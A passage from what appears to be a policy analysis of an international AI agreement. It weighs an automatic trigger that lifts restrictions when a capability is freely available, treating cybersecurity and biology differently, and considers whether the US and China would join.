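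Keeping the restriction wouldn't punish those people either. It would hold back defenders who obey the law while attackers used the free model. In cybersecurity, this is a good enough reason to make the trigger automatic. In biology, further releases could make the capability easier to find and use, and a mistake could be far worse, so the members should have a chance to vote. Paragraph 8 lets legitimate users use what attackers already have, but it also gives a country outside the agreement some influence over the rules its members follow.

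That power would matter much less if both the United States and China joined. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) rejects AI arms control altogether, pointing to how much AI could add to a state's power. If either country stayed out, its developers could set off the trigger without breaking any promise, and members would have to allow for that when choosing what to put in the annex.
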